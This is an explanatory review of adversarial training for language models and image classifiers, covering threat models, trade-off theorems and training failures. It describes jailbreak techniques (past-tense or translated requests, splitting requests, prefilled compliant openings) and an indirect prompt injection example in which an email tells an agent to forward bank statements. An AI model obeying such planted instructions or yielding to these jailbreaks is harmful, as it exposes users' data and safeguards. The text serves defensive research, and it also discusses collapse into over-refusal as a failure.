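# Blind adversarial training of language models: how it can destabilise them, and when it is justified

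## What adversarial training is, and what makes it blind

Adversarial training is a way of hardening a machine-learning model against people who want it to fail. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to behave well under the attack. Researchers first worked out the method on image classifiers. Developers now use it on large language models, which run chatbots and agents that read email, browse the web and run code for their users. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on attacks written by another model, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that training the attacker took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent OpenAI production model.

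The people training a model must choose which attacks to include, usually without good knowledge of the attacks it will meet after release. The training is blind to the extent that they lack this knowledge. A wrong guess wastes computing time and can also damage the model.

### The loop and its formula

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. An attacker searches for the change to an input that makes the current model behave worst, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model to behave well on the changed input. The attacker then searches again using the updated model, on which old attacks may fail and new ones may work.

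Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this loop fast enough to use. Their attack takes a single step. It computes whether making each pixel of an image lighter or darker would raise the model's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. This let them continually update the attacks against the current network while giving clean and attacked images equal weight in training. On handwritten digits, the error rate under this attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise within the same limits still misread 86% to 90% of the attacked digits, so the benefit came from searching for the worst change rather than from adding variety.

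Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the loop the mathematical form that work on language models still uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An input is x, its correct answer is y, and 𝒟 is the distribution from which such pairs are drawn; 𝔼 is the average over that distribution. The attacker's change to the input is δ, and 𝒮 is the set of changes the attacker may make. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the allowed change with the highest loss for each input. In the outer part, the trainer picks the parameters that minimise the average of those worst-case losses.

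Danskin's theorem guarantees that, for smooth functions, training on the current worst inputs improves this whole expression. Mądry and colleagues concede that real networks break the theorem's conditions, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in their experiments.

If the loss is small for every change in 𝒮, then no allowed attack works, but other attacks still might. Their digit network was trained against pixel shifts of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried within that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply once the shifts grew a little larger.

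The guarantee is also weaker in practice because attacks only approximate the inner maximum, and a weak attack makes the model look safer than it is. Mądry and colleagues used an attack of many small steps, and for a handful of images they restarted it from 100,000 random points. The losses it reached were close together, which is decent evidence that, for images, this kind of search is unlikely to find much worse changes.

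### From images to text

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, give a version for language models. With its innermost average written as a probability, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} P_\theta(\text{comply with } x \mid x')\Big]$$

Now x is a harmful request, and 𝔼 averages over many such requests. A(x) is the set of prompts that an attacker can build from x, and x′ is one of them. P_θ is the probability that the model complies with the harmful request when given x′. It is a probability because the model can respond differently to the same prompt.

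The aim has changed along with the symbols. An image classifier should keep the right label when the picture changes slightly. For a language model, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the output to stay safe whatever the prompt.

Searching for the worst prompt is much harder than searching for the worst picture. A pixel can be changed slightly but a word cannot, so there may be no word in the direction the calculation gives. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) classes the inner maximum in text as a hard combinatorial problem. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reported that attacks on language models took several orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in other domains. That figure is now out of date, because trainers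 have found substitutes that take less: continuous attacks, which shift the numerical vectors that represent the words instead of changing the words; attacks on the model's internal activations; and attacker models that learn to write attacks in bulk. The first two, though, are different from the attacks a user can make by writing a prompt. No user can type a shifted vector, and experiments are needed to find out whether a model that resists shifted vectors also resists sentences.

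A language model's outputs also cause difficulty. Whether a paragraph is harmful is a matter of judgment, unlike whether a label is correct, and researchers commonly leave that judgment to another language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. Models also produce their responses word by word. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that a model could learn to begin with a refusal when attacked, yet still comply when they made its response start with the first words of a compliant answer.

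The lack of an agreed list of allowed changes is the difficulty that matters most for blindness. For images, a small limit on the change to each pixel roughly ensured that the result looked the same to a person, but text has no such limit. Not every input that yields harmful content is clearly an attack either. Rando and colleagues note that asking a model to repeat a harmful passage the user has just supplied reveals no new weakness. Some effective attacks are very simple. Hu and colleagues report that adversarially trained models still comply when someone puts a harmful request into the past tense or translates it into another language.

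Rando and colleagues also report a more hopeful view, that the problem is simpler for language models because a model must never explain how to build explosives, whatever the context, whereas a classifier must answer "guacamole" for some pictures and not for others. They reply that an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which seems right. The hopeful view also doesn't help when the model must do something useful with the same text that contains the attack.

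### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they can change, what they know and what they want. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who looks for a prompt that gets the model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, and refusing is a correct response to that prompt.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party, not the user, plants instructions in material that the model reads while doing the user's task. For example, a user asks an agent to find the date of a meeting in their inbox, and a stranger's email there contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements. If the agent stops work when it sees the instruction, it prevents the theft but doesn't give the user the date. The agent should ignore the planted instruction, keep reading the rest of the mail as information, and report the date.

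He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, state this exactly, with two yes-or-no checks on every attacked run: did the agent complete the user's task, and did it carry out the attacker's? The share of runs with a yes to the second question is the attack success rate (ASR). In the standard form of reinforcement learning that they describe, the agent earns a reward of

$$r = U\,(1 - A)$$

where U is 1 if it completed the user's task and A is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. Only a run that gets both right earns anything. An agent that freezes at the first suspicious sentence scores zero, the same as one that obeys the attacker. The reward therefore discourages blanket refusal, although it gives the agent no hint about which of the two mistakes it made.

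Wallace and colleagues likewise score injections and jailbreaks differently. Against injections, the defending model has to ignore the malicious instruction and complete its original task. Against jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the model's answer comes to the most harmful one possible, so a refusal or a safe partial answer keeps the score low. If training rewarded refusal in both cases, anyone could stop an agent from doing its task by sending it a suspicious-looking email.

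The same work describes a full threat model for an agent. GPT-Red may alter one tool response, such as a single search result, or a small set of files without special privileges. It may not touch protected files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace, and it can try drafts on the target model a limited number of times. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these limits. Its goals include leaking simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory. This threat model is another form of 𝒮. OpenAI's researchers wrote it and tried to make it realistic, but it remains their estimate of what attackers will do.

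### Degrees of blindness

In blind adversarial training, the defender chooses the training attacks without good knowledge of the threats the model will face. Defenders can have more or less of this knowledge.

At one end, the defender knows the threat and can measure it. They have records of real attacks on a comparable system and can count how often each kind occurs and how often it succeeds. The image experiments also belong here, but only because the researchers chose 𝒮 themselves and then tested mostly inside it.

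When a threat is partly known, the defender can say where hostile text will enter and roughly what attackers want, but cannot list their methods. For example, the developer of an email agent knows that it will receive hostile emails, but not what they will contain. When a threat is unknown, the defender has thought of neither the route nor the method. A developer who had never considered past-tense requests was in that position with respect to them, however well they knew other jailbreaks.

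In the setting He et al. describe, the defender works in a sandbox before release, has the model's weights, knows exactly which text is hostile and where it sits, and can check both outcomes of every run. After release, the agent cannot know whether a document is contaminated, where the injection is, what the attacker wants or which method they used. He et al. also assume that the attacker knows the agent's architecture and defence and can query it repeatedly. If that is a fair picture, most adversarial training of deployed agents is blind to some degree, and it makes sense to ask which parts of the threat model the defender is blind about.

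Even after a defender has measured a threat, it may become partly unknown again, because the defence gives attackers a reason to change their methods. Wallace and colleagues observe that collections of attacks from human testers and from production are limited in size, and that models quickly overfit to the patterns in them while remaining open to adaptive attacks, which attackers revise in response to the defence or the model's responses. A stronger search brings the trainer closer to the true maximum over the set of attacks under consideration, but it doesn't by itself cure blindness to attacks outside that set.

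(The phrase has an unrelated earlier use: Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Adversarial Training*, applied it to a method for image classifiers that estimates the strength of the training attacks automatically, with no preset limit.)

### What "destabilise" can mean

People who warn that adversarial training destabilises a model may mean quite different failures, and evidence that one occurs often doesn't show that another does.

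The most literal kind of destabilisation is **training collapse**, in which a run ends in a degenerate model. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against their strong multi-step attack, the networks ended up giving every image the same label, although they could have learned to classify accurately if trained on clean images. Larger networks failed differently when trained on large one-step attacks. They overfitted to the narrow set of examples those attacks produced, did poorly on ordinary images and showed no resistance to the multi-step attack.

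For language models, the formula given earlier averages only over harmful requests, so a model that collapses into refusing every request gets a perfect score. Hu and colleagues add a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, partly to prevent this. An evaluator who measures only how often jailbreaks succeed will mistake the collapsed model for a robust one. The attacking model can also collapse. In early experiments with a single defending model, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker settle on a narrow class of strategies. The defending model may then still work but have learned less than it should, because the attacks it trained on were too similar.

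Adversarial training can also cause **damage to ordinary behaviour**, where the run finishes normally and the model still works, but less well. Researchers usually measure this by benign utility, the share of unattacked tasks that the model completes, and over-refusal, its refusal of harmless requests. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, an agent built on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of clean tasks before adversarial training and 15% after it. Theory gives reasons to expect some trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but accuracy doesn't always fall. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network made slightly fewer errors on clean images after adversarial training (0.84% compared with 0.94%).

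In the last failure, **traded weakness**, the model resists the attack it trained on but falls to some other attack more often than it did before training. Mądry and colleagues' one-step networks remained vulnerable to the multi-step attack, but this is a lesser failure because training left a weakness in place rather than creating one. Comparing two adversarially trained models with each other can't show that training created a weakness. That requires measuring the other attack's success rate on the same model before and after training, and a blind defender may not know which other attack to run.

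## Theory: what training against the wrong threats can cost

In a toy classification problem small enough to solve by hand, adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and can also make a model vulnerable to an attack it used to resist. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the problem to explain why image classifiers so often got worse at ordinary images after adversarial training. The theorems still hold, but the accompanying experiments used image networks from 2018 to 2020 and are now dated.

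### Accuracy against robustness

Each example in the toy problem belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, with equal probability. The classifier uses one strong feature and n weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature equals ηy, where η is a small positive number, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

One weak feature is hardly better than a coin toss, but the noise averages out over many. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time. If p is 0.95, a classifier does better by following this average than the strong feature.

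An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here, can move each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that it looks exactly as it would in the other class. This reduces the averaging rule's accuracy from 99.9% to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

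Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can combine the two scores. If its ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − d, then against this attacker

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\; d\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The proof needs only two numbers, each averaged over the two classes. Let α be how often the classifier contradicts both kinds of feature when they point to the same class. Let β be how often it sides with the strong feature when they point to different classes. Without an attack the weak features point the right way, so the classifier errs either by contradicting everything or by following a wrong strong feature:

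$$\text{ordinary error} = p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta \;\le\; d$$

Under attack the weak features point the wrong way. The classifier is then right if it sides with a correct strong feature, or if the strong feature is wrong too and it contradicts everything:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = p\,\beta + (1-p)\,\alpha$$

Multiplying the ordinary error by p/(1 − p) turns the β term into pβ, the same as in the second line. The α term becomes p²α/(1 − p), which is at least (1 − p)α because p is at least one half. So the robust accuracy can't exceed the ordinary error times p/(1 − p).

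With p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy (d = 0.01) therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 76%. At 95% ordinary accuracy the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. Almost all of the conflict between the two comes from the last four points of ordinary accuracy, which a classifier can only get from features that the attacker controls.

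Whether those points are worth giving up depends on whether an attack comes. In a second theorem, Tsipras and colleagues compare two ways of training a standard linear classifier on data of this kind. Ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on clean examples and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives p on both. Adversarial training therefore loses about four points of accuracy if no attack comes, but prevents a near-total loss of accuracy if one does.

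Guessing the right kind of attack but the wrong strength can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Tsipras and colleagues' normally trained network classified 92.2% of clean images correctly. When they trained against shifts of 2, 4 and 8 brightness steps out of 255, clean accuracy fell to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%. At the largest shift, mixing clean images into every training batch raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.9% to 37.6%.

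### One attack against another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, took nearly the same toy problem and added a second attacker. The first attacker can still change every feature by a little (an ℓ∞ attack). The second can change the features by a total of up to 2 (an ℓ1 attack) and can put all of that change into one feature, which is just enough to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1. I will call these the spread attack and the concentrated attack.

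Suppose the classifier receives an input whose strong feature looks positive and whose weak features look negative. It may be a positive example whose weak features the first attacker has flipped, or a negative example whose strong feature the second attacker has flipped. The two cases look identical, so any answer is right for one and wrong for the other. The classifier's accuracies against these two manipulations therefore add up to exactly 100%. A classifier that scores 95% against the spread attack scores at most 5% against the concentrated one, and no classifier's average over the two attacks beats that of one that always gives the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. They prove that, in a slight variant of the problem, the spread attack and small rotations or shifts of the image are also close to mutually exclusive.

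This is the main formal argument against guessing the threat. Before any adversarial training, the concentrated attack barely affects the averaging rule: changing one of 10,000 weak features by 2 moves their average by 0.0002, against a typical value of 0.03. Training against the spread attack makes the classifier drop the weak features and rely on the strong one, which lets the concentrated attacker control every answer. The training works as intended against the spread attack, but it leaves the model far more vulnerable to the concentrated attack, which its designer hadn't considered.

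Tramèr and Boneh's real networks behaved less dramatically. These are their results on CIFAR-10, as percentages of images classified correctly:

| Training | Clean images | Spread attack | Concentrated attack | Worse of the two for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against the spread attack | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Against the concentrated attack | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
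| Against the worse of the two | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

A network trained against the spread attack was only 16.4% accurate against the concentrated one, so guessing the wrong attack left it poorly protected. But a network without adversarial training scored 0% against the concentrated attack, so the training had failed to remove an existing weakness. A network trained on both attacks scored about four to five percentage points lower against each than a network trained on that attack alone. The theorem proves that resistance to one attack can increase vulnerability to another. The results on these photographs give no example of this, but Tramèr and Boneh cite earlier work in which it happened.

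Their networks for handwritten digits had a different problem, which some tests would miss. A network trained against the spread attack classified 66.9% of digits correctly under a concentrated attack that followed the model's gradients, the calculated directions in which the error grows, but only 15.0% under an attack that did not use gradients. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so small changes to a dark pixel did not affect the error, and the gradient gave the attacker no direction to follow. A defender who checked a guess about the threat using only the gradient-based attack would have overestimated the network's protection.

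Training against more threats doesn't fully solve the problem either. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on both spread changes and rotations. Its accuracy was 65.7% against whichever was worse for each image, but 56.0% against blends of a weaker rotation and a weaker spread change. On digits, the same comparison gave 83.8% and 62.6%.

### Do real data behave like the toy problem?

In the toy problem the classes overlap, because random noise has no upper limit and any set of weak features could have come from either class. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that classes of images don't overlap in this way. Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections, taking the distance between two images to be the largest difference at any pixel. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different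 classes were 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while experiments typically let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.031. The smallest gap in the four collections was 0.094, in photographs of house numbers, where the attacker's usual limit is also 0.031. That figure excludes three faulty images out of 73,257.

Such a gap is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose that every two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier picks the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier gives the same answer and loses no accuracy.

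The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train one. The classifier measures distances to every possible member of a class, and a training set contains only some of them. Yang and colleagues' own adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network got 99.8% of clean training images right but 83.5% of new ones, compared with 93.8% of new ones after ordinary training. Under attack, its accuracy was 50 points lower on new images than on training images. The researchers conclude that the problem is how current methods generalise. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped. On a house-number dataset, it raised one robust method's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalisation and stresses the amount of training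 data.

Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They argue that even where a perfect classifier exists, today's best models may owe some of their accuracy to fragile features, and robust training removes those features. I find the two positions compatible, because the data can allow a perfect classifier even if present models rely on fragile features.

The same reasoning applies to the conflict between attacks. One classifier can resist several attacks as long as no input can be reached from one class by one attack and from another class by a different attack. The toy problem violates this condition. Yang and colleagues measured only the spread kind of distance, so we can't tell from their figures whether photographs meet it. People can usually still recognise a photograph after either attack, which suggests that most photographs do.

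Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute this tradeoff to a shortage of data. They show that extra training examples can do harm even when every label is correct. In a simple case, the correct answer is always the value of the first of three features. The training set has one example, in which only the third feature is non-zero, so the answer is 0. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit, which are all zero. Adding a second correct example, with first two features of 1 and an answer of 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to one half on each of the first two features. This halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error in the second. The learner's overall error goes up if, across ordinary inputs, the second feature has more than three times the variance of the first.

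More data removes the ambiguity, and the inputs don't need human labels. In robust self-training, a developer trains an ordinary model, uses it to label a large pool of unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model on all the data. The added labels keep the robust model close to the ordinary one wherever ordinary inputs are common. Raghunathan and colleagues analyse this method for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled inputs. They prove that the robust model has no more ordinary error than the ordinary model, and that its error under attack equals its ordinary error.

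On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training reduced the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack, but did not remove it. Ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images and 0.8% under attack. Adversarial training reached 87.3% and 45.8% without the extra images, and 91.8% and 58.5% with them.

Raghunathan and colleagues saw the accuracy gap close as the training set grew, which seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who saw adversarial training help on very small sets and hurt on larger ones. Concurrent work by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues describe, could reconcile these results. The gap first widens with more data and then closes if the attacker is weak, but it never closes if the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer.

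Both replies take the attacker's set of changes as given. They make it plausible that a defender who has the right set can harden a model with little loss of accuracy. They don't help a defender who has the wrong set, because extra data and a better training method will only make the model better at resisting the changes in that set.

### What carries over to language models

The reassuring result from Yang and colleagues mostly doesn't carry over to language models. It depends on a measure of distance under which small changes to an input don't change the right answer. Text has no such measure, since one changed word can make a harmless request harmful, so nobody can repeat the measurement for prompts. The pessimistic bound from Tsipras and colleagues is also hard to apply, because nobody knows the value of p for a language model, so we can't use the 19% figure to predict anything about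 chatbots.

The argument about indistinguishable inputs applies more readily to language models, because it doesn't require a measure of distance between inputs. It requires only that the same input can come from two sources and that the right answer depends on which. For example, a toxicology student and a poisoner may ask how a poison acts in the same words. If the developer wants the model to help the student and refuse the poisoner, but the model has only those words to go on, then training it to refuse the poisoner more often also makes it refuse the student more often. A language model can reduce this conflict by giving the student a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous part, whereas a classifier must choose between two labels. An agent facing an indirect prompt injection also often has information beyond the words, such as the fact that an instruction arrived in an email and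 not from the user.

The toy problem's mechanism is also plausible for text. Ordinary training teaches a model to use any cue that helps, and an attacker can easily fake some of those cues. This is an analogy, though, and experiments are needed to measure how much usefulness real models lose.

Data is less of a constraint for language models than for image classifiers, because developers have plenty of ordinary prompts. The penalty that Hu and colleagues use to keep a model close to its original behaviour on such prompts resembles the anchoring in robust self-training. The proof for linear regression doesn't extend to this penalty, but it gives a reason to expect that the choice of ordinary prompts matters, and that they should resemble what users send.

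The theorems also assume a precise loss and an attacker who finds the worst change, and neither assumption holds for language models. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues noted that human experts still found more effective attack prompts than automated searches did.

### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory deals with simplified versions of language models. The most general negative result, in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026), concerns a model that must match one function exactly on a region of harmful inputs and a different function exactly on a region of benign inputs. If the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, no setting of its parameters can do both. This follows from the classical fact that two analytic functions that agree on any small open region agree everywhere connected to it. A model that matched the first function on the harmful region would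 therefore have to match it on the benign region too.

The theorem rules out only exact agreement, and approximate agreement would be enough for a developer. A steep S-shaped curve, for example, is analytic but can stay arbitrarily close to 0 on one side of a gap and to 1 on the other. The theorem therefore does not quantify the trade-off between safety and usefulness. It also assumes that inputs are continuous, whereas words are discrete.

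Other results concern linear transformers, which are simplified versions of the networks inside language models. They solve small statistical problems from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies data made of noisy clusters, much like the data in the toy problem. The best robust learner for such data can still lose accuracy, and a section of the paper covers this trade-off.

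Two further results are more encouraging for a defender with partial knowledge. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) models a jailbreak in which the attacker adds a suffix to the prompt. In the model, the suffix is a number of corrupted examples, M_train during training and M_test afterwards. The bound on the error under attack depends on

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

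If attackers make their suffixes 100 times longer, the defender can keep this ratio steady by making training suffixes only 10 times longer. So, at least in this model, a defender who knows the attack method can be wrong about the suffix length without much harm.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask whether a model that resists shifted vectors also resists attacks made of words. For linear transformers on regression tasks, they prove an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the shifts used in training grow. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which turns words into vectors. These values measure how much the matrix stretches or shrinks different directions. Fu and Wang present this as the first theoretical explanation of why training against continuous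 attacks protects against jailbreaks made of words. However, the proof covers only linear transformers, and the actual error may be far below the bound.

In both cases, training on one attack protects against another, which is what a blind defender needs. But this protection depends on a known mathematical link between the two attacks. In one case the second attack is a longer suffix of the same kind, and in the other it consists of words that the embedding table maps to vectors. Neither kind of training has such a link to a harmful request rephrased in the past tense.

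## Experiments on the training run: how it breaks down

The theorems in the previous section assume that training succeeds against the attacks the defender has chosen. In practice, training sometimes fails even against those. Researchers documented two such failures in image classifiers in 2020. Those networks are long out of date, but similar failures have since appeared in language models.

### Two failures in image classifiers

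A multi-step attack makes training slow, because each extra step needs another pass through the network. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, asked whether the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues could replace it. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs against shifts of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. They then tested each network with a 50-step attack, restarted from ten random points. These are the percentages of images classified correctly:

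| Where the training attack starts | Size of its one step | Clean images | Under the multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 8 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| A random point within the limit | 8 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| A random point within the limit | 10 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| A random point within the limit | 16 | 86.1 | 0.0 |

Two of the four networks had no resistance to attack, and one of them had the highest clean accuracy in the table. A network trained on a seven-step attack reached 82.5% accuracy on clean images and 50.7% under attack, but its training took 69 minutes instead of 12.

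Within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), the failed networks went from reasonably robust to 0% accuracy under the multi-step attack, even on their own training images. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. In a run plotted in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under the multi-step attack suddenly fell around the 13th epoch, while accuracy under the one-step attack suddenly rose. A trainer who tracked only the one-step attack, which was the one used in training, would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement.

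Wong and colleagues suspect that the training attacks were too similar to one another. A single step of 8 from the original image moves a pixel by exactly 8 or not at all, so the network never trains on a shift of 3 or 5 and can remain vulnerable to one. When the researchers ran the multi-step attack on a collapsed network, the shifts it found tended to lie between zero and the limit, whereas on a healthy network they lay near the limit. Starting from a random point adds intermediate shifts to the training attacks. A step of 16 removes them again, because it reaches or overshoots the limit from any start between −8 and 8, and the attack then trims the shift back to exactly 8.

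*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to the same defect as in Tramèr and Boneh's digit networks, whose gradients no longer pointed the attacker towards harmful changes. Both explanations may be right, but neither settled the matter. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) criticises existing remedies for lacking an adequate explanation of the mechanism, and *SORA* (2026) still treats catastrophic overfitting as a problem that fast training methods must overcome.

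Wong and colleagues concluded that training attacks can be weak as long as they span the whole threat model. This helps a defender who is short of computing power, but is less useful to a blind defender, who doesn't know what the attacks need to span.

Using the stronger attack doesn't guarantee a good run either. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks on the multi-step attack and measured their error on attacked test images. The error was lowest, at 43.2%, soon after they first cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

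Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. The network resists the multi-step attack on the images it trained on but falls to the same attack on new images, whereas a network with catastrophic overfitting resists only one form of attack. Ordinary training rarely has this problem, and practitioners commonly train for as long as they can.

In 2020, nobody could explain why robust overfitting happens. Rice and colleagues tried lowering the learning rate more gradually, which smoothed the curve but made the best result worse. Larger networks had lower errors overall, but the gap between their best and final errors remained. Penalising large weights, masking parts of images and blending images all did worse than stopping early. Early stopping also explained much of the field's apparent progress. The original method of Mądry and colleagues had an error of 43.2% when stopped at its best point.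 The published error for TRADES, a newer method that researchers had regarded as a substantial advance, was 43.4%.

Shi, Liu and Cao later proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) that robust overfitting is avoidable in principle. If the classes are well separated, the data are good and the attack is not too large, a big enough network can fit its attacked training examples almost perfectly and still do well on new ones. Like Yang and colleagues' proof, theirs doesn't show that training will find such a network.

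### Training on shifted word vectors

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained five open language models on continuous attacks, which shift the vectors that represent words. The models have 2 to 7 billion parameters, and all are small and old by today's standards.

Each training example contains a harmful request x, a harmful reply ŷ and a safe reply y, which is always the same one-sentence apology. The attack adds a small shift to the vector of every word in the request. Over ten steps, it adjusts these shifts to make the harmful reply more likely. A limit ε, set in proportion to the average length of the model's word vectors, caps the size of each shift. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a sum of three terms:

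$$\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

Here f_θ is the probability that the model gives a certain reply, δ is all the shifts together, and (x_u, y_u) is an ordinary request with a good answer. The toward term falls as the apology becomes more likely under attack, and the away term falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely. The utility term falls as the model gets better at ordinary requests, which outnumber harmful ones seven to one in the training data. Xhonneux and colleagues call this version CAT.

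One CAT update to a 7-billion-parameter model took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2, a method that Mazeika and colleagues published earlier in 2024. R2D2 uses much the same three terms but searches for attacks made of real text.

The away term is dangerous because it has no lowest value. The toward and utility terms reach their minimum of zero when the model gives the wanted reply with certainty, but the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Cutting the harmful reply's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the away term by 4.6. Cutting it from 0.01% to 0.0001% lowers the term by another 4.6, although the second cut makes no practical difference.

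Training can make the model less useful in exchange for these worthless gains. Xhonneux and colleagues gave the away term a weight of 0.5 and the utility term a weight of 1, so making the harmful reply a million times rarer lowers the total by 6.9, enough to offset the increase from making a good ordinary answer a thousand times rarer. In their preliminary runs, the away term tended to dominate, and the models in which it had fallen furthest generally stopped answering harmless requests. Pushing the toward term too hard caused similar problems.

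Their remedy is a cut-off for each term. Once the away term falls below −5 (a probability of about 0.7%), further gains count for only a thousandth as much. The toward term's cut-off is 0.5 (a probability of about 61%). The printed formula has its inequality the wrong way round, but the appendix describes the intended rule. A floor on the away term is not enough by itself. Mazeika and colleagues had suggested basing the away term on the probability of *not* giving the harmful reply, so that the term can't fall below zero. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this and couldn't find a model that was both robust and at all useful.

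They also developed a second method, CAPO, which replaces the three terms with a bounded preference loss:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

The quantity h measures how much the safe reply's lead over the harmful one has grown compared with θ₀, the model before adversarial training, run without an attack. Training aims for a fixed value of h, which is 2 when β = 0.25. At that value, the ratio of the safe reply's probability to the harmful one's is about 7.4 times what it was in θ₀. Going past the target raises the loss, so training does not keep making the harmful reply less likely. CAPO therefore needs no ordinary examples to prevent collapse, but it does need an unattacked reference. When Xhonneux and colleagues also attacked the original model's input,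 in a closely related preference loss, training became unstable.

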